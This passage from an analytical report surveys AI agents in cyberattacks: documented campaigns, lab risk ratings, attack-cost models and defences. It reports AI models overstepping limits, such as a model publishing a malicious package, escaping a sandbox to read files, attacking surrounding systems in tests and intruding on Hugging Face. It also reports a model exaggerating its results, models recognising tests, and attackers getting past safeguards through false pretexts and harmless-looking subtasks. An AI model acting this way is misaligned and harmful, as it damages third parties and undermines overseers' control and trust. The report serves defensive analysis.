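Recent results suggest that developers can reduce the behaviour considerably. Anthropic rebuilt the situation in which Mythos 5 had published its malicious package and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

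Anthropic found that the same two newer models had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a new test. Adding more RL environments designed to teach good behaviour lowered these rates, which may explain some of the improvement. RL can therefore help reduce the problem, even though it may also be a cause.

The fall from 80% to 30% is a large improvement, but developers run many such agents. If each run carried an independent 30% risk, the chance of at least one severely harmful action in ten runs would be 97%. The actual risk in ordinary work is probably much lower, since users don't normally tell a model to carry out a cyberattack. But the newer models have also had lapses outside simulations. While testing Mythos 5.1, a partner of Anthropic saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

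It is also unclear how far the 30% figure applies to the real internet, and Anthropic is cautious about this. In the test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Against a real target, they might hold back, or they might mistake it for a simulation and attack.

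## What have real attackers done with autonomous agents?

Since 2025, people have deliberately used language-model agents to attack organisations, unlike the intrusion at Hugging Face, which no attacker ordered. Almost everything the public knows about these deliberate attacks comes from companies that sell AI models or security services. These companies usually learn of an attack because the attacker used their model, a victim hired them to investigate, or the attacker left a server unprotected. Attacks where none of these happens may never become public.

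### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described a group that Anthropic believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

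The attackers chose the targets and built a harness that gave Claude ordinary penetration-testing tools. They told Claude it worked for a legitimate security company and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then scouted networks, searched for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The attackers made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as when to move from scouting to exploitation and which data to take.

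Anthropic knew this because it could read the group's exchanges with Claude. Those exchanges are a detailed record of what the agent did, but outsiders could not check Anthropic's account because the company published no server addresses or other traces that defenders could look for in their own logs. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so a person still had to check them. Anthropic said Claude tried to log in to systems including container registries, which store the files containers start from, but it did not describe the takeover of a victim's cloud account.

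### From interest to use

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, describes growing interest in agents but reports no evidence of their use in real attacks. The group draws on misuse of Google's Gemini models and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit. Its finding seems to contradict Anthropic's account, but each company was reporting mainly what it had seen itself.

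The closest case in the February report involved APT31, a Chinese group that asked Gemini to analyse flaws and write test plans for particular American targets. The group claimed to be trying out HexStrike, a free tool that lets a language model run security programs. In March, Mandiant still did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

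The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that a suspected Chinese group used HexStrike and Strix, another free tool, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike's agent chose its own scouting tools and kept a lasting record of what it found, while Strix's agents looked for flaws and checked that they were real. GTIG does not report a successful break-in in this case.

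The May report also covers the first zero-day exploit that GTIG believes criminals developed with AI. It let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login step of a popular administration tool. GTIG inferred this from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model helped write the exploit, but they don't show that an agent ran an attack. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and GTIG may have prevented this by alerting the software's maker.

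GTIG adds that leading models are good at spotting this kind of mistaken assumption in code but struggle with the complex authorisation rules of large companies. Such rules determine most attack paths in a cloud.

### A hijacked cloud as a base

The September edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* includes a case in which agents worked from inside a cloud. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker, probably after money, compromised an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to steal credentials from others. The attacker planned, built and carried out the operation in under six hours and obtained thousands of credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

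The attacker supplied a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents then managed the scans, fixed errors and changed the addresses they worked from. Because the traffic came from the victim's cloud, it was harder to tell apart from legitimate activity. CyberInsider reports that GTIG considered the operation's speed and independence new, but not its techniques.

The evidence for this intrusion comes from an investigation by Mandiant, not from the attacker's boasts or a model's account of its own work. But the attacker already had access to the cloud when the agents started, so the case shows how useful a hijacked cloud can be to agents and provides little evidence about whether they could have broken into it.

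GTIG also found an unprotected server running a system called Recon, which organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services. Another Chinese group tried to design an agent with Gemini's help, but Google disabled the group's accounts while it was still trying to build one. As of September, GTIG had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

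That same month, the security company GreyNoise described a much larger campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages printers. The attacker used hundreds of agents that combined OpenAI's Codex harness with a DeepSeek model. NDTV reports that the campaign compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a victim's machine in just under four hours, and later compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

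The four hours are more informative than the 26 seconds because an ordinary program can send a working exploit to many machines at once, and attackers did this long before language models. The agents helped by shortening the development and testing that came first. PaperCut's maker had disclosed the flaws only four days before the campaign began, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

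### Free tools, many targets

In autumn 2026, reports of attacks with free penetration-testing tools became common. Google and Mandiant published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), about these tools, at the end of October. ARTEX directs a group of agents through the stages of an intrusion, from scouting to lateral movement. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, government bodies, hospitals and other organisations.

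The best-documented tool is Cairn, which shows a language model the facts an operation has established so far and lets it choose one next action. Cairn runs the action, records the result as a new fact and repeats the process. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) examines 25 operations from August and September, probably run by one person or a small team collecting intelligence for China.

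The attackers targeted at least 19 organisations and got into, or took data from, 10 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). They often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. At an American teachers' union, Cairn recorded access to more than a million member records. At a standards body, the attackers overwrote a live ballot document in cloud storage. This was a real attack on a cloud service, but they didn't need to find a path through permissions because anyone could change files in that storage location.

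People did more than type the goals. Someone had collected shared passwords for one target beforehand, and the attackers had added their own package of exploitation instructions to Cairn. They also seem to have compared models, since they switched from DeepSeek V4 Flash to the stronger V4 Pro when a target proved hard to breach. Unit 42 concludes that the agents increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. Most of the flaws were familiar, such as weak passwords and old software.

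Amazon found an exception in which another operator, starting on 8 September, gave Cairn a list of addresses at East Asian universities and the goal of taking control of a machine. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that the agents spent about 16 hours on one server without success. They then collected about 80 usernames from public pages and spent six hours trying more than 30,000 username and password combinations, which also failed. Finally, they discovered a zero-day in a medical imaging program and went from exploring the program to writing files on its server in about 11 minutes.

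The operator stepped in for one session, to give the agents access to a second university's network and direct them to other machines there. Amazon knows this because the attacker's copy of Cairn, including the prompts and the agents' output, was open to the internet. The case shows that an agent can find and use an unknown flaw without being told where to look. Such a search can also be easy to detect. The agents made 30,000 logins in six hours, more than 80 a minute, and a university that limited or investigated failed logins could have noticed them well before the agents found the zero-day.

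Criminals use the same tools. The security company Gambit traced a campaign that combined Cairn with Strix and a third tool, Hermes. The campaign compromised at least 27 companies, mostly to steal payment cards. NorForge, another security company, found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels. The largest group behind them had run over 1,100 attack projects, each of which is an attempt and not necessarily a successful attack.

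### Turning patches into exploits

On 16 November, the fourth 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had, for the first time, automated both finding and exploiting flaws without a human in the loop. The evidence came from an unprotected server that hosted a system called exploit_agent and was connected to several commercial and locally run language models.

When the maker of a popular web application releases a security update, exploit_agent compares the old code with the new, which often reveals the flaw that the update repairs. The system then writes an exploit for that flaw and launches it without approval. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the server also held stolen data and programs for use after a break-in, including one that removed other attackers' back doors. A person must still have built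 the system and decided what it should attack. The data on the server suggests an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

This is a significant step, but the finding has clear limits:

- The system exploits n-days that the software's maker has already fixed, so an organisation that has installed the update is safe. Finding one is also easier than finding a zero-day, because the update shows where to look.
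- Google has not published the number of victims, and Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that there is no verified list of affected organisations either. Comments on the server were in Russian, which is weak evidence of where the operator came from.
- Google has not tied the stolen data to any particular exploit that the system generated. The operator could have stolen it by other means, such as guessed passwords.

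Headlines about the first fully autonomous cyberattack therefore overstate the evidence. The server shows that someone built an autonomous system and also stole data, but the published evidence does not connect the two. exploit_agent was also labelled a "pilot" on the server, which suggests that its operator was still testing it. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, so it apparently does not count this case as one. Google also has a commercial interest, and its short summary of the finding, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, promotes one of its security products.

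Amazon's case is stronger evidence of what an agent can do alone, because it connects a particular flaw to a particular break-in, and the flaw was a zero-day. But exploit_agent may matter more in practice, because every security update gives it new flaws to work on and many organisations take weeks to install updates.

GTIG says that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They produce a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code, which gives defenders a chance to catch them. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also found that agents used standard tools and left distinct traces in several campaigns. However, security companies are more likely to discover noisy attacks and careless operators, so the known cases may make agents look clumsier than they are. TechRadar reports that Google expects espionage groups that depend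 on stealth to use such systems selectively.

### Has anyone trained their own attacker?

There appears to be no public evidence that a criminal or state group has trained its own attack agent with RL. Where investigators have identified the model behind an attack, a laboratory had trained it. The table shows the different ways attackers obtained these models.

| How attackers obtained the model | Example | Who trained the model |
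|---|---|---|
| Used a commercial service under a false pretext | Claude Code in the 2025 espionage campaign | Anthropic |
| Used models that did not refuse | GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 in the operations Unit 42 examined | Zhipu and DeepSeek |
| Stole access through a victim's cloud | AI services resold on underground markets | Commercial developers |
| Ran models on their own computers | Some of the models connected to exploit_agent | Not published |
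| Bought access to a supposedly independent criminal model | Xanthorox | Commercial developers |

Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, lists paid AI services and cloud computing among the things attackers now steal. In some incidents Mandiant investigated in 2026, an intruder ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day on the victim's cloud account, and the worst cases reached $1 million. Underground shops resell stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. These attacks on clouds succeeded, but the intruders wanted computing power and model access, and the cases are not evidence that an agent carried out the break-ins.

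Xanthorox shows why sellers' claims about their AI tools are unreliable. Its operators advertised it as an independent model, and a buyer could easily have believed that criminals had trained it themselves. GTIG found that it relied on commercial models whose safeguards the operators had bypassed.

Several practices in these reports resemble RL but are not RL. For example, Infosecurity Magazine quotes Google's description of frameworks that use "real-time execution feedback to dynamically adjust tactics". RL uses feedback to change the model's adjustable numbers, so what the model learns carries over to the next attack. In a framework like Cairn, feedback changes only the text the model reads before its next action, so without saved notes the model would carry nothing over to the next operation.

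GTIG saw attackers try a plug-in that gives Claude a digest of more than 85,000 real flaws collected by a Chinese bug-reporting platform. Here too, the model consults the material while it works but hasn't been trained on it. Other attackers ran agents on deliberately vulnerable test systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable before using them. This is closer to RL because it provides a practice environment and a way to tell success from failure. But an agent that rewrites an exploit until it works has improved only the exploit, not the model.

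Attackers could also copy a model's abilities by *distillation*, which trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. GTIG found one attempt to extract Gemini's reasoning with more than 100,000 prompts. It attributes the attempts it observed in 2025 to companies and researchers, not to the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Distillation is a form of imitation, so a criminal model made this way would not be evidence that its makers had used RL.

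Lack of need probably explains the lack of evidence better than cost does. GTIG calls the price of model access and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, but Normann and colleagues needed only about $121 of computing to train a small model to escalate privileges. It is harder to build practice systems, design a reliable reward and find someone who can run the training. Attackers can avoid this work as long as capable models that don't refuse are available. The group that Unit 42 studied, for example, switched to Pro when Flash failed.

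These attackers probably still benefit from the RL that laboratories use to train their models, although the attack reports cannot show how much.

The lack of evidence deserves more weight for some attackers than for others. Criminals with unprotected servers have exposed their prompts, notes and stolen data, so signs of training might well have come to light too. A state group that trained a model on its own computers and secured its servers would leave much less to find. The victim's logs would record what the agent did, but not how it learned to do it. Proof would probably require training records, code that calculates rewards, or a modified copy of a model from the attacker's own systems.

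## How do defenders estimate the danger?

To decide how much to spend on security, a company needs to know what AI lets attackers do and how cheaply, regardless of who trained the model. Researchers estimate this by comparing the cost of an attack with and without AI. AI laboratories sort their models into risk levels, and government agencies combine test results with reports of real incidents. These methods measure different things, which partly explains the disagreement about how serious the threat is.

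### What an attack costs, stage by stage

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced AI is dangerous mainly because it could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap. A test score alone does not show whether a model could do this, because excelling at a task that takes a human attacker an afternoon will hardly make attacks cheaper.

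The Google DeepMind researchers use a standard division of an attack into seven stages. The attacker scouts the target (*reconnaissance*), builds an exploit or malicious program (*weaponization*), gets it to the target (*delivery*) and triggers it (*exploitation*). The attacker then establishes a lasting foothold (*installation*), sets up a channel for controlling it from outside (*command and control*), and carries out the theft or damage (*actions on objectives*).

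The method starts with a set of typical attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven types after analysing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks. They then identify each attack's *bottlenecks*, which they define as stages that take at least 10% of the total resources. Finally, they test models on the work those stages require and use the results to estimate how much AI would reduce the resources needed for the whole attack.

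To check the bottlenecks, ten Google security experts estimated the cost of repeating 13 high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards. They assumed that a Google expert of median skill would do the work without AI, and the researchers valued the expert's time at $500,000 a year.

| Stage | Average share of cost | Average cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | $206,700 | 9 |
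| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | $44,800 | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | $525,000 | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | $15,800 | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | $8,300 | 2 |

If weaponization cost nothing, these attacks would be 36% cheaper on average. Making the last four stages in the table free would save only 28%.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the shares, because a single case can dominate them. Excluding the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 lowers the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500. This implies that the experts estimated the cost of that stage of SolarWinds at about $6.6 million, or 97% of the cost of the attack. For six of the 13 attacks, only one expert made the initial estimate, and a second expert then commented on it.

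### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an intrusion takes a human attacker 100 days of work, and an agent makes some stages cheaper.

| Stage | Human alone | Getting in costs a tenth | Building the exploit costs half | All stages but the theft cost a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout the target | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Build the exploit | 55 | 55 | 27.5 | 5.5 |
| Get in | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
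| Find a path to the data | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Steal the data | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 95.5 | 72.5 | 19 |

In general, if a stage makes up a share s of the cost and becomes k times cheaper, the attack costs

1 − s(1 − 1/k)

of what it did before. A tenfold saving on the cheapest stage reduces the total by 4.5%, while halving the dearest one reduces it by 27.5%. However large k becomes, the saving can't exceed s.

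The last column shows how the bottleneck moves. Work falls by a factor of 10 in four of the five stages, but only by a factor of 5.3 for the attack as a whole. Stealing the data now takes more than half of the total work, up from a tenth. Defenders therefore have to repeat the analysis as models improve.

The result also depends on how often an attacker can reuse the work. If the same exploit works on 100 targets, writing it takes 0.55 days per target, and halving that time saves 0.6% of the 45.55 days that each target now requires. Scouting and finding a path then take the most time. An agent that only writes exploits would therefore speed up a single targeted attack a great deal but this kind of mass campaign very little.

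In a cloud intrusion, an attacker who holds a valid credential may not need an exploit. That would take 55 days off the example, and finding a path would then make up a third of the remaining time. Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven attack types, none of which works through cloud permissions, and their scheme has no separate stage for moving between accounts. Their averages are therefore a poor guide to how much effort an attack through cloud permissions takes.

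Cost estimates also leave out part of the danger. The experts' estimates assume a skilled attacker, who saves money through automation, but an amateur who cannot write an exploit gains a new ability. Speed matters too, because an attack that ends before anyone reads the alerts is more dangerous than one that costs the same but takes a month.

When Rodriguez and colleagues applied their method in March 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 tasks, a score that is now long out of date. They concluded that models mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets. They presented attackers' likely savings as a heat map rather than as amounts of money.

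AISI thinks its range The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours. At $500,000 for a year of 2,000 working hours, that labour would cost about $5,000. A rough estimate puts the cost of Claude Mythos Preview at about $2,900 per success in April 2026, which would be a saving of less than half. On Zero Energy, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, but Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the saving for an actual attacker is unknown.

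### How laboratories set risk levels

OpenAI uses test results to assign models levels that trigger safeguards. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines the High level for cyberattacks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the conditions for Critical, the next level up. A model reaches either level by meeting one of two conditions.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Develops working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely | Does so for flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, without human help |
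| Carrying out attacks | Gives meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants | Plans and completes new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
| When OpenAI requires safeguards | Before release | During development as well as before release |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that defines the levels, sets the difference in safeguards. This difference matters for the cloud because a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as the intrusion at Hugging Face showed.

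OpenAI's ratings for its newest models rose quickly. It released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that rating. In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's decision to rate both GPT-6.2 models as Critical too.

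These ratings depend partly on judgement. OpenAI rated Astra Critical based on benchmarks and expert assessments, in which the model built complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The definition of Critical doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how to test whether a system is "hardened", so another company could interpret the same results differently. OpenAI also rates its own models, and it has a commercial reason to avoid a rating that delays a release. This makes its Critical rating more credible, though a high rating also advertises a model's skill to security customers.

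A rating describes what a model can do without safeguards, not how likely an attack is. OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The ratings also do not measure skill with cloud permissions. An attack that uses only authorised requests involves no zero-day, so it could count towards a rating only under the condition about carrying out attacks.

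OpenAI considers two ways a Critical model could cause harm: an attacker might misuse it, or the model might attack something on its own. To estimate the second danger, OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a similar test, GPT-6 Cyber left a forbidden service alone 99.93% of the time when it had no safety instructions. At that rate, 10,000 runs would include about seven violations.

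Results like these may not carry over to real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

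Other laboratories have used different standards. In 2025, Google DeepMind assessed its Gemini 2.5 models against a threshold that a model crosses if it makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. In the worked example, an agent that made only four of the five stages ten times cheaper would not cross this threshold. Anthropic's policy at that time had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, although the company tested its models' ability to carry them out. The companies' ratings therefore can't be compared directly, and a model that OpenAI would call Critical might not cross another company's threshold.

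### What governments conclude

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a broader view because it also sees what happens to victims. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, it judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to the end of August 2026. It had to help with 337 of them, of which 80 were nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through a flaw in an internet-facing application, a deceptive message, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service.

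All four are old methods, which supports the NCSC's view that AI mainly exposes neglected weaknesses. But the NCSC's 88% figure covers how attackers got in, not whether they were people or AI agents. The agents in recent campaigns also guessed passwords and exploited flaws in public-facing software, so their attacks would fall into the same categories as a human attacker's. The figure could therefore stay at 88% even if the share of attacks carried out by agents rose from zero to half.

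The review also includes an NCSC forecast of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in the UK within two years, probably by hostile states such as Russia or China.

When AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, the NCSC's tone became more urgent. It called the results a significant step up and advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports. The agency's Peter Haigh added that the range may be better protected than many real company networks. But he also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

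In a passage that Mathur quotes, AISI describes what still separates a test result from a real attack. Developers monitor and restrict their best models, and an attacker would also need to gain initial access and then avoid or outrun the people defending the network. The restrictions on leading models help only until attackers can get equally good models without them. According to AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the open-weight model Kimi K3 was still significantly behind the leaders in July. This gap gives defenders some time, but the leading models of July were well behind those of November.

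### Facts and forecasts

In its August report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI called attacks by groups of agents "a credible near-term threat for enterprise organizations" and expected them to become more sophisticated than that intrusion. Google went further in November and announced that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived. Both companies sell AI tools for defence, and OpenAI's report recommends using more of them.

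Others emphasise how familiar the attacks are. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agent "followed a standard escalation shape" once inside. The developer and blogger Willison cites the company's view that a human could have found and used the same exploits, and that the main difference was speed. In May, the Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale", but noted that they most often used it for research and troubleshooting, as other people do.

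These positions differ less than they seem to. Even OpenAI's report states that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". The dispute is about what follows from this. A company's expected losses depend on the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage a success does. If attacks become five times cheaper and attackers make five times as many attempts, expected losses rise fivefold even without new techniques. This would most affect organisations that were safe mainly because nobody found them worth attacking.

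A familiar technique can also have serious political consequences. Schneier argues that the Hugging Face intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese, and asks why OpenAI does not face criminal charges.

| Claim | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents mostly use familiar techniques | Fact | OpenAI, Hugging Face and the NCSC largely agree |
| Agents make attacks faster and cheaper | Fact | Broad agreement on the direction, few measurements of the size |
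| Fully autonomous attacks have begun | Fact, but depends on the definition | A system launched exploits without approval, but nobody has publicly tied it to a particular victim |
| Sophisticated autonomous attacks will come within three to six months | Forecast | Google's expectation in late 2026 |
| Agents will attack the UK's critical infrastructure within two years | Forecast | The NCSC's judgement |

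Better records could settle the factual questions. For example, if victims' logs showed which exploits came from the system in Google's exploit_agent case, investigators could tell whether it had broken into anything on its own. Part of that dispute, however, is about what counts as fully autonomous. It is too early to check the forecasts, but Google's will be testable by mid-2027.

### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

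*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, a November 2026 article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had entered public records that year by the middle of the month, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase, but found that attackers had exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws. People who doubt the more alarming forecasts can cite that figure.

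This is good evidence that most newly discovered flaws never lead to an attack. Many are hard to exploit, affect little-used software or would give an attacker nothing useful. A defender who treated all 100,000 as equally urgent would waste most of their effort.

A steady share is weaker evidence that the danger has stayed the same. A share of 1.4% corresponds to about 1,400 exploited flaws, and if the total number of flaws doubles while the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. The share also doesn't show how many organisations attackers hit through each flaw, and it includes only exploitation that someone noticed.

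For clouds, the figure leaves out a large part of the problem, because public records list flaws in widely used software but not an individual customer's mistakes in granting permissions. An attack path made entirely of authorised requests would not raise either number.

### Attack policies and language-model agents

OpenAI's ratings and the NCSC's warnings concern large general-purpose models, so they are not evidence that an attack policy trained in a simulator could move through a company's cloud.

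The cost method suggests that such a policy would currently add little to the danger. The policy only chooses steps, so other software has to scout the target, supply the exploits and carry the steps out. In the worked example, a perfect policy that made finding a path free would cut the attack's cost by 15%. With a valid credential, it would cut the cost by a substantial third, but the attacker would also have to build a realistic simulator and pay for training. A planner or a language-model agent could do the same job without either.

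The experiments are no more alarming, with very little evidence from real networks and none from a defended cloud. The simulator experiments did not test whether a trained policy can reach its target in unfamiliar, monitored cloud accounts more often than a planner or a language-model agent, or with fewer suspicious requests. Evidence that it can would be a good reason to raise the estimate.

Language-model agents are a more serious danger than reinforcement learning because they can reduce the effort needed at nearly every stage of an attack, and attackers already use them. The threat to organisations with weak passwords and outdated software is documented, but the threat to a well-run cloud with active monitoring is still largely a forecast, since nobody has published a success rate against such a target.

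How much reinforcement learning (RL) adds to this danger is unknown, because the ratings and cost estimates apply to finished models. RL can make a narrow skill much cheaper, as the 83-fold saving in the experiment by Normann and colleagues showed. But where a general model can take over a whole test network for $168, cutting the cost of every step 83-fold would save only $166 per attack. A well-funded attacker would gain more from a higher chance of success or a lower chance of detection.

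## Which defences hold against an agent that searches?

An agent that searches for a way into a system can fail because there is no way in, or because someone stops it before it finds one. Suppose each attempt finds an opening with probability p and alerts someone who ends the intrusion with probability d, and that the agent otherwise tries something else. It then gets in with probability

p / (p + d).

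The table shows the result for some invented figures.

| Chance that an attempt exposes the agent | 1 attempt in 100 finds an opening | 1 attempt in 1,000 finds an opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5%, from monitoring | 67% | 17% |
| 5.5%, from monitoring and decoys | 15% | 2% |

Without monitoring, closing nine out of ten openings only delays the agent, raising the average number of attempts it needs from 100 to 1,000. If the system is monitored, closing them cuts the agent's chance of success from 67% to 17%. Limiting permissions, dividing networks and installing updates all lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, while monitoring and decoys raise d, the chance that an attempt is detected. Researchers have tested some of these defences against agents much more than others.

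### Fewer routes to find

*Least privilege* means giving each person and program only the permissions their work requires. *Segmentation* divides a network into parts that can communicate only where they need to. Both remove connections from the graph an intruder searches, and training can't help an agent find a path that doesn't exist. But closing one route achieves less if another remains, as in the two-route example.

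Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested whether removing a route stops a language-model agent. The target was a mock web service that leaked a working key on one of its pages. A model with 4 billion parameters, told where to find the page and the protected records, exported the records in all 20 attempts. After Ghifiardi removed the leak, the model failed in all 20. The design almost guaranteed this result, because the leak was the only planted weakness and the agent could make just eight requests per attempt. A stronger agent in a real cloud would look for another weakness. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the Astra models found routes that nobody had planned.

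Short-lived credentials expire automatically, which should stop an attacker who steals one and comes back days later. They do less against an agent that uses the credential within seconds, or that still controls the machine when a new one arrives. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommended blocking outbound connections by default and keeping fewer permanent credentials, according to ITWeb. Both this advice and the case for short-lived credentials rest on general security practice, not on experiments with agents.

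Changing a network's addresses can make what a trained attack policy has learned out of date, though it removes no routes. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) trained attackers on five versions of a simulated network that differed only in their addresses, then tested them on a sixth. The new addresses alone could make trained policies perform much worse. Language-model agents could still succeed often, though they sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions. Changing addresses would therefore work best against trained policies, which no known attacker has used.

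### Repair as a bottleneck

A security update that fixes a flaw removes a step from every attack path that relies on it. This is enough against a system like exploit_agent, which attacks flaws that already have a fix, if the owner installs the update in time. For newly discovered flaws, somebody first has to write the update, and AI now finds flaws much faster than people repair them.

The best public figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source developers search for flaws with its Mythos models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that by May, Anthropic was calling the gap between finding and fixing flaws a major challenge. In November, the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's figures in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had reported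 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 appeared in its public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* gives the breakdown.

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

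Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since early September. At that pace, the 4,866 open reports would take more than 50 years to clear, so either repairs have nearly stopped or the ledger is missing recent ones.

One cause is that people have to check the reports. In October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, so those maintainers have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and analysed 34. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low-severity.

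The ledger understates the project's usefulness. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it lists only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself, and omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. But clouds also depend on open-source software, including Kubernetes, and there is a backlog of open-source flaws to repair. Updates also can't correct permissions that customers granted by mistake.

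### Decoys

A decoy is a fake machine, file or credential that no legitimate user needs, so any use of it suggests an intruder. Decoys also make an intruder's observations less reliable. If three of four credentials an agent finds are fake, using one at random has a 75% chance of raising an alarm.

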